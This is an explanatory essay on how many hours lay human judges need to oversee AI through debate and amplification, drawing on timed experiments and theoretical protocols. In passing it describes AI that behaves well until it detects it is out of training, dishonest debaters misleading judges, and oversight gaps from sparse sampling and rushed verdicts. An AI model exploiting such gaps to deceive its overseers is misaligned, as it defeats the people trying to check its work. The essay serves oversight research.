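# The time and attention cost of using lay judges to oversee AI

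## Why the hours of lay judges matter in overseeing AI

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Developers train many current systems on human verdicts. A person marks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one in the time available. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper from Google DeepMind, describes an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would take too long to confirm that a single such contract does what the client wanted.

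Supervisors can lack skill or time, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes both shortages in its definition of the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already raised the shortage of time with the example of a machine that cleans offices. Ideally somebody would spend a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has those hours for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Ten years later, the shortage of time may be the more pressing one. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They were writing about code and experiments inside AI companies, where the reviewers are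 specialists, and they knew of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes.

### Debate and amplification

Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday destination, where one AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first AI then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge does not read a full comparison of beaches and climates, because each debater gains by going straight to the most important point. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds,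 training should push both systems towards the truth, and the judge can follow one line of argument and still benefit from the others without reading them.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, a method in which a hard question is split into easier subquestions, answered by people or by models trained on people's answers, and recombined. Someone who cannot rank every holiday destination might ask an AI assistant which places are warm in February and which ones the traveller's documents allow her to enter, and combine the replies into a recommendation. The assistant learns to produce that recommendation in one step, which lets it handle harder subquestions in the next round. At the start, the assistant's replies are random and the person does all the work. To save the person's time, a second model learns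 to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Irving and colleagues thought debate would take fewer steps on the holiday question, because two turns are enough if the judge can rank any pair of places, while amplification needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of places (about ten layers for a thousand destinations, if each layer compares pairs).

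It is still uncertain how well either method works with people as judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about short stories they had not read, with human debaters who had read them. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% when they had only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. When GPT-4, now an old model, replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models with AI judges and found a gain in three of five pairings. The gain occurred where the AI critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a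 leading AI company using such a protocol in production, so any estimate of the hours needed is a projection.

### Lay judges and how to choose them

A lay judge is a person without expertise in the subject who decides whether an AI's answer or action is right or acceptable. Whether someone is a lay judge depends on the question. A cardiologist, for example, is a lay judge of a tax return. Debate is meant to make such people useful. In the contract example, an opposing AI could point to a flaw in a few lines of text, and a reader could then decide fairly quickly whether the flaw was real.

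One reason to use lay judges is that specialists are few and expensive. Another is independence, since company staff would be judging their employer's product. Some questions are also more about what is acceptable than what is correct, and on these a verdict from people who resemble the public may have more legitimacy than one from engineers. However, Irving and colleagues themselves raised the concern that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that debate may help only judges whose reasoning is above some threshold. Whether ordinary people reach that threshold is an empirical question.

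The usual proposal for getting both independence and legitimacy is sortition, which means choosing people by lottery, usually with an adjustment so that the group resembles the population. The OECD describes a two-stage version in which organisers invite a very large number of people at random, then draw the members by lot from those who volunteer. In a comparative study for the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that the second draw usually matches the population on at least gender, age, geography and some measure of income or education. They argue that random selection shields a process from partisan and wealthy interests, and that people trust it because a lottery is hard to rig. They also concede that it is statistically imperfect. Even if the second draw corrects for characteristics such as age, it selects only from people who volunteered.

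A mini-public is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes mini-publics ranging from citizens' councils, often with 15 members meeting for a day or two, to citizens' assemblies of about 100 people who work on a question for some 20 days. Assemblies organised with Anthropic and OpenAI have already discussed what the public wants from AI.

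Mini-publics normally write recommendations on broad questions rather than decide cases. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research body, which says an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it is purely technical, needs only a yes or no, or requires an immediate response. Many of the decisions an AI makes would meet at least one of those conditions. Lay judges who rule on individual cases are therefore more like a trial jury than a citizens' assembly, even if the same lottery picks them.

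### Counting the hours

A case is one AI answer, action or decision put to judgment. A judgment is one person's verdict on one question within a case, and a judgment-hour is one hour of one person's time spent judging. The total follows by multiplication:

H = N × f × q × k × t

H is the number of judgment-hours, and N is the number of decisions the AI makes in the period. The sampling rate, f, is the share of those decisions that people judge. Each case needs q human answers. A panel of k lay judges decides each case, and every member gives all q answers. Each answer takes t hours.

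Suppose a travel company's AI recommends a million holidays a year and people judge one in a hundred of them. For each case, five people judge whether Bali is the better choice and whether the passport objection is sound, taking six minutes per answer. The total hours, H, are then 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 10,000, roughly what six full-time employees work in a year. Judging every recommendation would take a million hours. These inputs are invented, and measured times per judgment vary widely with the length and difficulty of the material.

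If each hour of judging requires r further hours of recruitment, instruction and practice, H hours of judging take H × (1 + r) hours in total. The size of r depends heavily on how long people stay. If someone needs two hours of preparation and then judges for eight, r is 0.25, but if they leave after two hours of judging, r is 1.

Every factor can come down, at a price.

A company can lower N by letting its AI decide less, which sacrifices some of the AI's intended benefit, or by bundling many small decisions into one case. Bodkin and colleagues use bundles that may contain hundreds of code changes or hundreds of AI agents running at once, and their auditors examine each bundle as a unit. A bundle takes longer to understand than any of its parts, so a larger t offsets some of the saving.

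Lowering f saves the most and is the easiest change to make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that limited human oversight will probably keep an AI from doing harm in the average case but can miss rare failures, including an AI that behaves well until it has evidence that it is out of training. Predicted verdicts, which are a model's forecasts of what human judges would decide, can fill part of the gap when no human is asked. Irving and colleagues expected such forecasts to settle most debates because they thought judging a debate was easier than taking part in one. The forecasts are cheaper than human judges but less accurate than careful human review, and someone still has to compare some of them with real verdicts.

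Debate lowers q by having the judge follow one line of argument, so the judge depends on the debaters to find the right line. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 46% of the wrong verdicts came in sessions where the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, observe that earlier theoretical work had established which problems debate can solve in principle but had not analysed how much of a debate the judge must inspect. They measure this in bits of the transcript, and nobody has a way to convert those bits into minutes of a person's attention.

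If only one person judges each case (k = 1), that person's prejudices can decide it. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for bias, but five judges take five times as many hours as one.

Cutting t means rushing the judges. In a third of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after switching sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. Some of this haste came from the experiment's design, which deducted points for each extra round to simulate limited time and attention. A real oversight scheme with a budget would put similar pressure on its judges.

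Cutting the time spent instructing judges also affects the quality of their verdicts. A debater should win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent's other points were persuasive. Irving and colleagues thought people might find this rule so unnatural that they would need explicit instruction in it.

### Judging in training and judging in deployment

Lay judges can do their work at two stages of an AI's life, and the same formula gives very different totals for each.

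During training, the model learns from verdicts, and N is the number of training examples submitted for judgment. The developer chooses that number, and it stops growing when training ends. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a system trained by debate can afterwards answer directly, without a debate or judge. Humans' share of the work can also be fairly small. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. At one minute each, 30,000 examples would take 500 hours and 30 million would take 500,000 hours. However, those experiments used toy puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the human, and the researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

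Deadlines in training are loose, but they exist. Elasky and colleagues note that developers typically collect human labels separately from the training run, which delays the run and can leave people grading output from an outdated version of the model.

In deployment, a verdict checks an action or stops it, and N keeps growing for as long as people use the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects human judgment of every action by very powerful future models to be too costly in training and even more so in deployment. Deadlines are also tighter in deployment. A verdict meant to prevent a non-refundable flight booking has to arrive before the AI pays. A late verdict may still lead to a refund or a correction, but it can't prevent the booking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two situations where human supervision scales badly, which are when agents act faster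 than a person can review and when the work is outside the reviewer's expertise.

Judges' mistakes also have different consequences in training and in deployment. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training, leaving only systematic bias. That would make one judge per training example defensible. In deployment, a single mistaken approval lets that action through, however accurate judges are on average, so the case for a larger panel is stronger.

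Some schemes keep training the system while it is in use. Buhl and colleagues propose that debate evaluate every answer and action, and that the developer retrain the model on the results at regular intervals. They restrict this to low-stakes settings, in which the most harm any one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If verdicts take twice as long to reach the model, it makes twice as many decisions before they can correct it, and the possible damage doubles. People could hardly judge debates at that pace, and in the proposal a simulation of human judges decides them. People instead spend their hours making the judgments that the simulation imitates, and Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their scheme.

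## How long one judgment of an AI debate takes

The time a person spends on one answer, t, is the easiest factor in the formula to measure, but few researchers have set out to measure it. Most wanted to know whether debate makes judges more accurate, and they mention time in passing or give a debate's word count. Calculating an average often requires dividing one published total by another.

### Timings from 2025 and 2026

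*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 11 minutes per session. The 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptics. In each debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, both citing sources. The debate had three rounds, and the judge could question either side after each one. The judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate, and wrote a justification.

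The 11-minute average covers 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half of the time, so debates alone may have taken slightly more or less. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's gain of 6.9 percentage points is equivalent to one more correct verdict for every 14 or 15 debates, which together take more than two and a half hours to judge.

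People took less time in the experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), although the material was more specialised. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, in effect a debate with one turn per side. The median participant spent 18 minutes on a tutorial and then 29 minutes on the four questions, or about seven minutes each. The researchers excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question, so times would be shorter in a scheme that kept such judges.

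Those seven minutes did little for accuracy. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three out of four, and participants were right on 71%. Someone who accepted the model's answer every time would have done slightly better without spending any time. Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which an overseer most needs to catch.

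*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers a comparison from outside debate. It concerns requests for a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. A reviewer reads the case files and decides whether the request meets each of several requirements. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case, while the study allowed inexperienced participants up to ten, a limit based on averages from a pilot. Practice may therefore cut the time by more than half. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which favours speed over caution. An oversight scheme with deadlines would have to choose its own default.

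The most recent experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), used shorter debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with a limit of 100 words per turn, so a whole debate had at most 600 words. The researchers collected 507 judgments on scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger flight. Among the 92 people who judged one debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This gain was larger than the one Rahman and colleagues found, but it left judges only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

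### Older experiments with short stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports many more judgments. Its human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the full text, defended different answers over three rounds. For each turn, the model drafted 16 arguments, and the system used the one that another copy rated most persuasive. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked those that matched. In the main experiment, transcripts could not exceed 900 words.

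The 21 human judges, whom the researchers had trained and selected, picked the right answer in 88% of debates. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Language model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. These accuracy figures are out of date because current models argue and judge far better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but the time people need to read 900 words has probably changed much less.

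Khan and colleagues report 6,476 human judgments and more than 1,000 hours of annotators' time, which works out to an average of at least nine minutes per judgment. Annotators earned $35 an hour, so the average judgment cost at least $5.40. Both averages assume that the hours cover all 6,476 judgments. Those judgments seem to include training rounds and some made without a transcript, which were presumably quicker. If the hours covered only the 3,315 judgments in the first eight experiments, the average would be at least 18 minutes.

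Reading took up only part of this time. Judges also had to state how confident they were and explain every verdict in writing. In the sessions where they could question the debaters, they waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round to appear.

The price of a judgment depends more on the labour market than on the task. Carro and colleagues paid the people who judged single debates an average of about £17 an hour, so ten minutes of judging cost roughly £2.80.

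Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories in their 2023 experiment with human debaters. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. Nineteen people took part, both as debaters and as judges. Twelve belonged to a university debating team and six to the research team, so although the judges didn't know the stories, they had far more practice with arguments than most of the public.

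Sessions in that experiment averaged about 1,000 words. The totals from Khan and colleagues imply a pace of at most 97 words a minute, including the time for deciding and writing. At that pace, a session takes a little over ten minutes. Debates were 68% as long as sessions with a single adviser, ending after an average of 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. Judges in debates also saw little of the source material, since the debaters quoted only 3.5% of a story that ran to about 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. Judges lost some accuracy as a result. They scored 84%, while Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5% on these questions, a few of which were ambiguous or wrong.

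Participants in this experiment could take their turns whenever they liked, although the researchers set aside weekly hours to keep debates moving. If two people have to wait for each other, ten minutes of judging may be spread over days. AI debaters remove most of this delay.

### A working figure of ten minutes

Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate of how long one person takes to judge a short debate, with a transcript of roughly 600 to 1,000 words. Recchia and colleagues recorded seven minutes, Rahman and colleagues recorded 11, and the minimum derived from Khan and colleagues is slightly under ten. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from seven to 18 minutes. At ten minutes per answer instead of six, the travel company in the earlier example needs about 16,700 hours a year instead of 10,000.

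The working figure is how long judges took, not necessarily how long they needed to judge correctly. Judges who spent around ten minutes were right 88% of the time about stories with verified quotations, but only 70% of the time about COVID-19. A developer who wants 88% accuracy on the harder material can't assume that ten minutes will be enough, or that giving judges more time will raise accuracy to that level.

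It also leaves out judgments that a scheme pays for and then discards. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses. They dropped some people at random to balance their groups and others for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. If an oversight scheme lost the same share, each usable ten-minute judgment would require 13 to 14 minutes of judges' time.

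### What extra minutes buy

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 points for each extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% added 0.17 points, more than the penalty for three extra rounds, while raising it from 95% to 99% added only 0.06, slightly more than the penalty for one. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so the penalty affected only their place on a leaderboard.

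Some judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8%, right after changing their mind. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these are a handful of cases. The researchers suggest making judges wait for at least one more round in both situations. This rule would add fairly little reading time overall. One more round makes a debate of average length over a third longer, but only judges who would otherwise have stopped at those points would have to read it.

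More careful reading might also help, since the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that misreading or overlooked evidence contributed to 25% of all the mistakes in their debates. In 67% of all the mistakes, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and slower reading cannot recover evidence that neither debater presented.

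Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions during a debate were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. They had expected questions to help by steering the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. For reading comprehension, at least, it makes sense to save the minutes judges would spend writing questions and waiting for replies.

The same researchers tried arguments of 80 to 110 words and arguments of 300 to 350 words. Judges who read finished transcripts were 86% to 92% accurate across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, but the models and instructions also varied, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Carro and colleagues had some judges read the debate and then discuss it in small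 groups for three to ten minutes, and accuracy stayed at about 62%.

A scheme can also raise accuracy by keeping only the confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. At ten minutes per judgment, each verdict kept then takes a little over 15 minutes of judging time. Based on the totals, about 77% of the discarded verdicts were also right, but somebody has to decide those cases in another way, and a second judge or a specialist would add to the hours.

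Confidence predicted accuracy less well in the other experiments. Judges who were at least 95% sure in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 88% of the time, only four points above the overall average. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% by keeping only verdicts with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, but just 27.6% of verdicts passed, so each one kept took 3.6 times as much judging time as an ordinary verdict. Discarding unsure judgments therefore adds less judging time where judges are already accurate than on unfamiliar subjects, where it is needed most.

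### Technical debates

Short stories are an unusually convenient subject for debate because the evidence fits in a single document, the vocabulary is ordinary, and a computer can check whether quotations are genuine. Most of the work developers would want lay judges to oversee lacks at least one of these features.

Unfamiliar concepts are one reason to expect longer judgments. Researchers at New York University tried debate on computer code, with five judges who could not program but had already judged debates about stories. The judges saw a short function and an input, and had to decide which of two outputs the function would produce. A debater who says that a loop stops one step early must first explain what a loop is, and the judge must understand the explanation before weighing the claim. The judges could use a search engine but opened fewer than one website per session on average.

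The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten sessions with a single adviser, and then abandoned the design. The models, GPT-4 Turbo and later Claude 3 Opus, could not argue competently for the wrong answer on easy functions, and both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. Judges did so well with a single adviser that the pilots did not reproduce the danger they were meant to test, which was that an expert AI can mislead a layperson. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how long a judge needs to reach a sound verdict on code when the debaters are skilful. Current models are much better at programming and would probably make the test harder for the judge.

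Verified quotations also save time. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations, and the researchers warn that without verification the dishonest debater could invent a different story. When debaters cite a medical trial or a building regulation, software may be able to confirm that the words are genuine, but somebody still has to check that they mean what the debater claims. If a debate depends on three sources and each takes four minutes to find and read, the judge's time rises from ten minutes to 22.

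This kind of checking doesn't always improve a verdict. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that other tools, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics, could replace verified quotations, and they expect these tools to make judging faster and more accurate.

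The effect of length is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose a technical debate is 10,000 words long, about 11 times the limit that Khan and colleagues set. At 97 words a minute, the fastest pace their totals allow, the whole judgment would take about an hour and three quarters and cost $60 at their rate of pay. This may overstate the effect of length, because writing an explanation takes about as long after a long debate as after a short one. If the judges spent half of the original nine minutes deciding and writing, they read at about 194 words a minute, and the long debate would take 56 minutes. Both estimates assume that judges read technical prose as quickly as an argument about a science-fiction story, and neither includes time to learn concepts or look up sources.

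If judging each answer took an hour and three quarters, the travel company would need more than 170,000 hours a year instead of 16,700. Few holiday choices justify a 10,000-word debate, but the legal contract of several thousand pages might well require one.

In theory, a judge could avoid reading most of a long debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse a form of cross-examination in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts it or points to a single faulty step. The judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge must inspect is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, plus three, so doubling the number of steps adds one bit. A computation with a million steps requires about 23 bits.

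The judges in the experiments with stories read whole transcripts, and nobody has shown that people can reliably judge in the way this theory describes. The theory requires an argument made of steps that can each be judged right or wrong on their own. Many arguments about law or medicine do not divide cleanly into such steps, and even in mathematics, a judge who goes straight to line 4,000 of a proof may have to spend several minutes looking up definitions from line 12.

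## How many human answers one case needs under debate and amplification

The ten-minute estimate covers one answer from one person, but a case can require many answers. Debate and amplification differ most in how many they require, which is the factor q in the formula.

Amplification would be very expensive if people did all of it. If they split a question into b subquestions, split each of those in turn and continue for d rounds, the questions form a tree. The total number of questions is

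(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If each question is split into three subquestions, over four rounds, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. At ten minutes each, answering them all takes just over 20 hours. The travel company from the earlier example, which reviews 10,000 recommendations a year, would need about 200,000 hours if one person answered each question and a million if five did.

Even 121 answers may be too low a count, because each of the 40 questions above the bottom row requires a person to write three subquestions and then combine three answers, which makes four decisions rather than one. Mistakes also add up, so if each answer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 121 are right only about 30% of the time.

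### Letting a model answer the subquestions

In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a person handles only one of the 121 places in the tree, splitting one question and combining the AI assistant's replies. Once the assistant has learned from this, its own replies already include one level of splitting. The tree therefore gets deeper each round, but no person ever sees more than one level.

The model that imitates the person, called the human predictor, takes over most of the remaining work. People have to keep supplying examples throughout training because the assistant's replies change as it improves, and the predictor has to learn how a person would respond to the new ones.

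The experiments covered five puzzles, and the program that stood in for the person answered between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per puzzle. One puzzle asked where an item ends up if someone repeats the same shuffle 40 times. The program split this into two questions that each covered 20 shuffles, and 7,000 calls were enough for the predictor to learn the pattern.

If each call took a person ten minutes, each puzzle would have required between 1,000 and 4,000 hours of human time. If the trained system then handled a million cases, 24,000 answers would amount to one for every 42 cases. But the experiment used a program, which answers without delay and consistently, so it doesn't show how long people would take to supply examples of a less clear-cut rule.

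### Timing people on pieces of a book

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a timed trial with real people. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. The people who trained it worked on one piece at a time, either writing a summary for the model to imitate or choosing the better of two it had written.

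For a passage of several hundred words, Wu and colleagues estimated 2.5 minutes for reading, four minutes for writing a summary and 1.5 minutes for comparing two summaries. When people compared three summaries of the same passage in one sitting, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading time. Across the levels of the tree, writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as judging a short debate. Reading an entire book took over 12 hours and summarising it another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of those tasks.

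By these timings, people doing the whole tree themselves would have spent almost 22 hours on the two hundred passages, at 6.5 minutes each, and another four to six hours on the two dozen or so summaries above them. The total is about twice as long as reading the book and summarising it outright. Splitting the work saved human time only because the model did nearly all the pieces.

People needed to work on roughly a twentieth of each book's tree of summarizing tasks. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, plus the summary combining that group, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every part of the tree.

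The summaries were mediocre. On a scale from 1 to 7, just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, and the average was well below that of summaries by people who had read the book. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of any of the parts. One reason is that people rated each summary only against the text directly beneath it, so a mistake in a low-level summary was treated as fact at the next level up. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal.

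GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they would not make this mistake, but a lay judge who sees only one piece of a case still could.

### People who see one step each

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested how well people do in that position. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A colleague added quotations against it. Each participant then saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the participants, taken together, found every step likely.

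Ought counted judgments, not minutes. A claim with one layer of subclaims had 4.2 steps on average, and each step received 7.5 judgments, so one claim about a one-page review took 32 judgments. A simpler version, in which quotations supported the claim directly, took seven. The version with subclaims classified 69% of claims correctly, and the simpler version 65%. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and under other cut-offs accuracy fell as low as 55%, barely better than guessing. The extra layer required four and a half times as many judgments and raised accuracy by four percentage points, a difference that may be due to chance.

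Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and many were misled because they could not see the rest of the text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the film's reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Elsewhere the reviewer mentioned that one of them had finished college, but the person arguing against the claim could not find a short quotation that made their age clear. Longer quotations would have helped but taken longer to read.

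### Following one disputed path

In debate, two AI systems split the problem into parts, and the judge follows only the part they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change, and its opponent objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge then has to find out which version is installed and can ignore the rest of the program.

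A path from the top of a tree to the bottom passes through d + 1 questions. In the tree of 121 questions, that is five questions, or 50 minutes at ten minutes each. The difference between answering one path and answering the whole tree grows quickly with depth, as the following figures for three subquestions per question show.

| Rounds of splitting | Questions in the whole tree | Hours for the whole tree | Questions on one path | Minutes for one path |
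|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 2.2 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 121 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 6 | 1,093 | 182 | 7 | 70 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 14,800 | 11 | 110 |

Five answers is probably an overestimate for the tree with four rounds. In the timed experiments, judges read every round of a short debate in about ten minutes, so one answer can cover several levels. If the debaters agree on everything except the last claim, the judge may need to decide only that claim. A reasonable range for q in this example is one to five.

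No human looks at the other 116 questions. In amplification, people trust that a model has learned to answer such questions as they would. In debate, they trust that the opponent would have attacked a different branch if that had been a better way to win. That trust is justified only if the opponent can tell which branch is weak.

### Checking one step of a long computation

In cross-examination, the judge checks a single step that one debater has singled out, which takes even less reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) give an exact count for computations in the form of a circuit. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two yes-or-no values into one. An AND gate gives yes only if both inputs are yes, and an OR gate gives yes if at least one is.

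Suppose a circuit determines whether a traveller may enter a country. Alice, an AI debater, claims the answer is no, and her opponent Bob claims it is yes. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, including the last one, which gives the answer.
2. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the address of that gate in Bob's message.
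4. The judge looks up three values, namely the gate's output and its two inputs.
5. The judge compares them with the rule for that kind of gate. If Alice has written yes for an AND gate with the inputs yes and no, Bob wins. If the gate is correct, Alice wins.

Bob also wins if he points to the last gate and Alice's own record has a yes there.

Alice cannot hide a false answer in this procedure. The facts that enter the circuit, such as the passport's expiry date, are fixed, and the judge can look them up. If her final value is wrong, her record must contain a first gate whose output is wrong. Both inputs to that gate are right, so the judge can see the error from its two inputs and its output alone. If her record is entirely correct, any gate Bob names will pass.

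For a million gates, the address takes up about 20 of the 23 bits required, and the three values take up the rest. For a billion gates, the total is 33 bits. Reading an address requires no judgment, and software could display the right step. The person only has to answer one small question, so q is one whatever the size of the circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a version that resembles the path through a tree. The debaters start at the last gate and take turns pointing to an input that supports their side, until they reach one of the original facts. The judge reads one bit per level and one more at the end. That is few bits for a shallow circuit, but for a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

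Their main theorem extends the result to every problem that debate can efficiently decide, a class called PSPACE/poly. A computer with unlimited time can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, n, given some fixed advice for each input length. For all these problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to log n. In the proof, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation a judge would use to reach a verdict on it, and Bob points to an error in her record, so the judge no longer needs to read the whole debate.

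No protocol can do much better. With ℓ yes-or-no readings, a judge can reach at most 2^ℓ different places in the input, so an answer that may depend on any of a million bits requires at least 20 readings. If the judge chooses at random where to look, the minimum is still at least 17. The researchers conclude that around 20 readings are enough for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. That is slightly optimistic, because the theorem allows for a multiple of log n. If computing the verdict takes a circuit with n³ gates, their formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read for a problem of that size.

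### When people would answer differently

The judge in the 2026 paper looks up facts and applies a rule, so none of these bits is a human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding human value judgments as an open problem. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), did count human opinions. It studied computations in which some steps depend on what a person would say. The debaters predict the person's answers from what they have learned, and only the judge can ask a real person. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs much less.

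If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human answers needed for one case is constant. Someone checking an AI's legal contract would read a fixed number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or 10,000.

People often disagree, however, and the protocol for these cases needs more human answers. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study because its method is flawed. The AI must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is clear, say 75%. If the opposing AI challenges this estimate, the judge puts the question to many people. The first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

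The number of human answers needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than K points. For a given K, a longer argument doesn't need more answers, so when K is small and the argument is long, the protocol needs far fewer answers than checking every step once. In the worst case, K grows as fast as the number of steps, and the protocol needs more answers than checking every step once.

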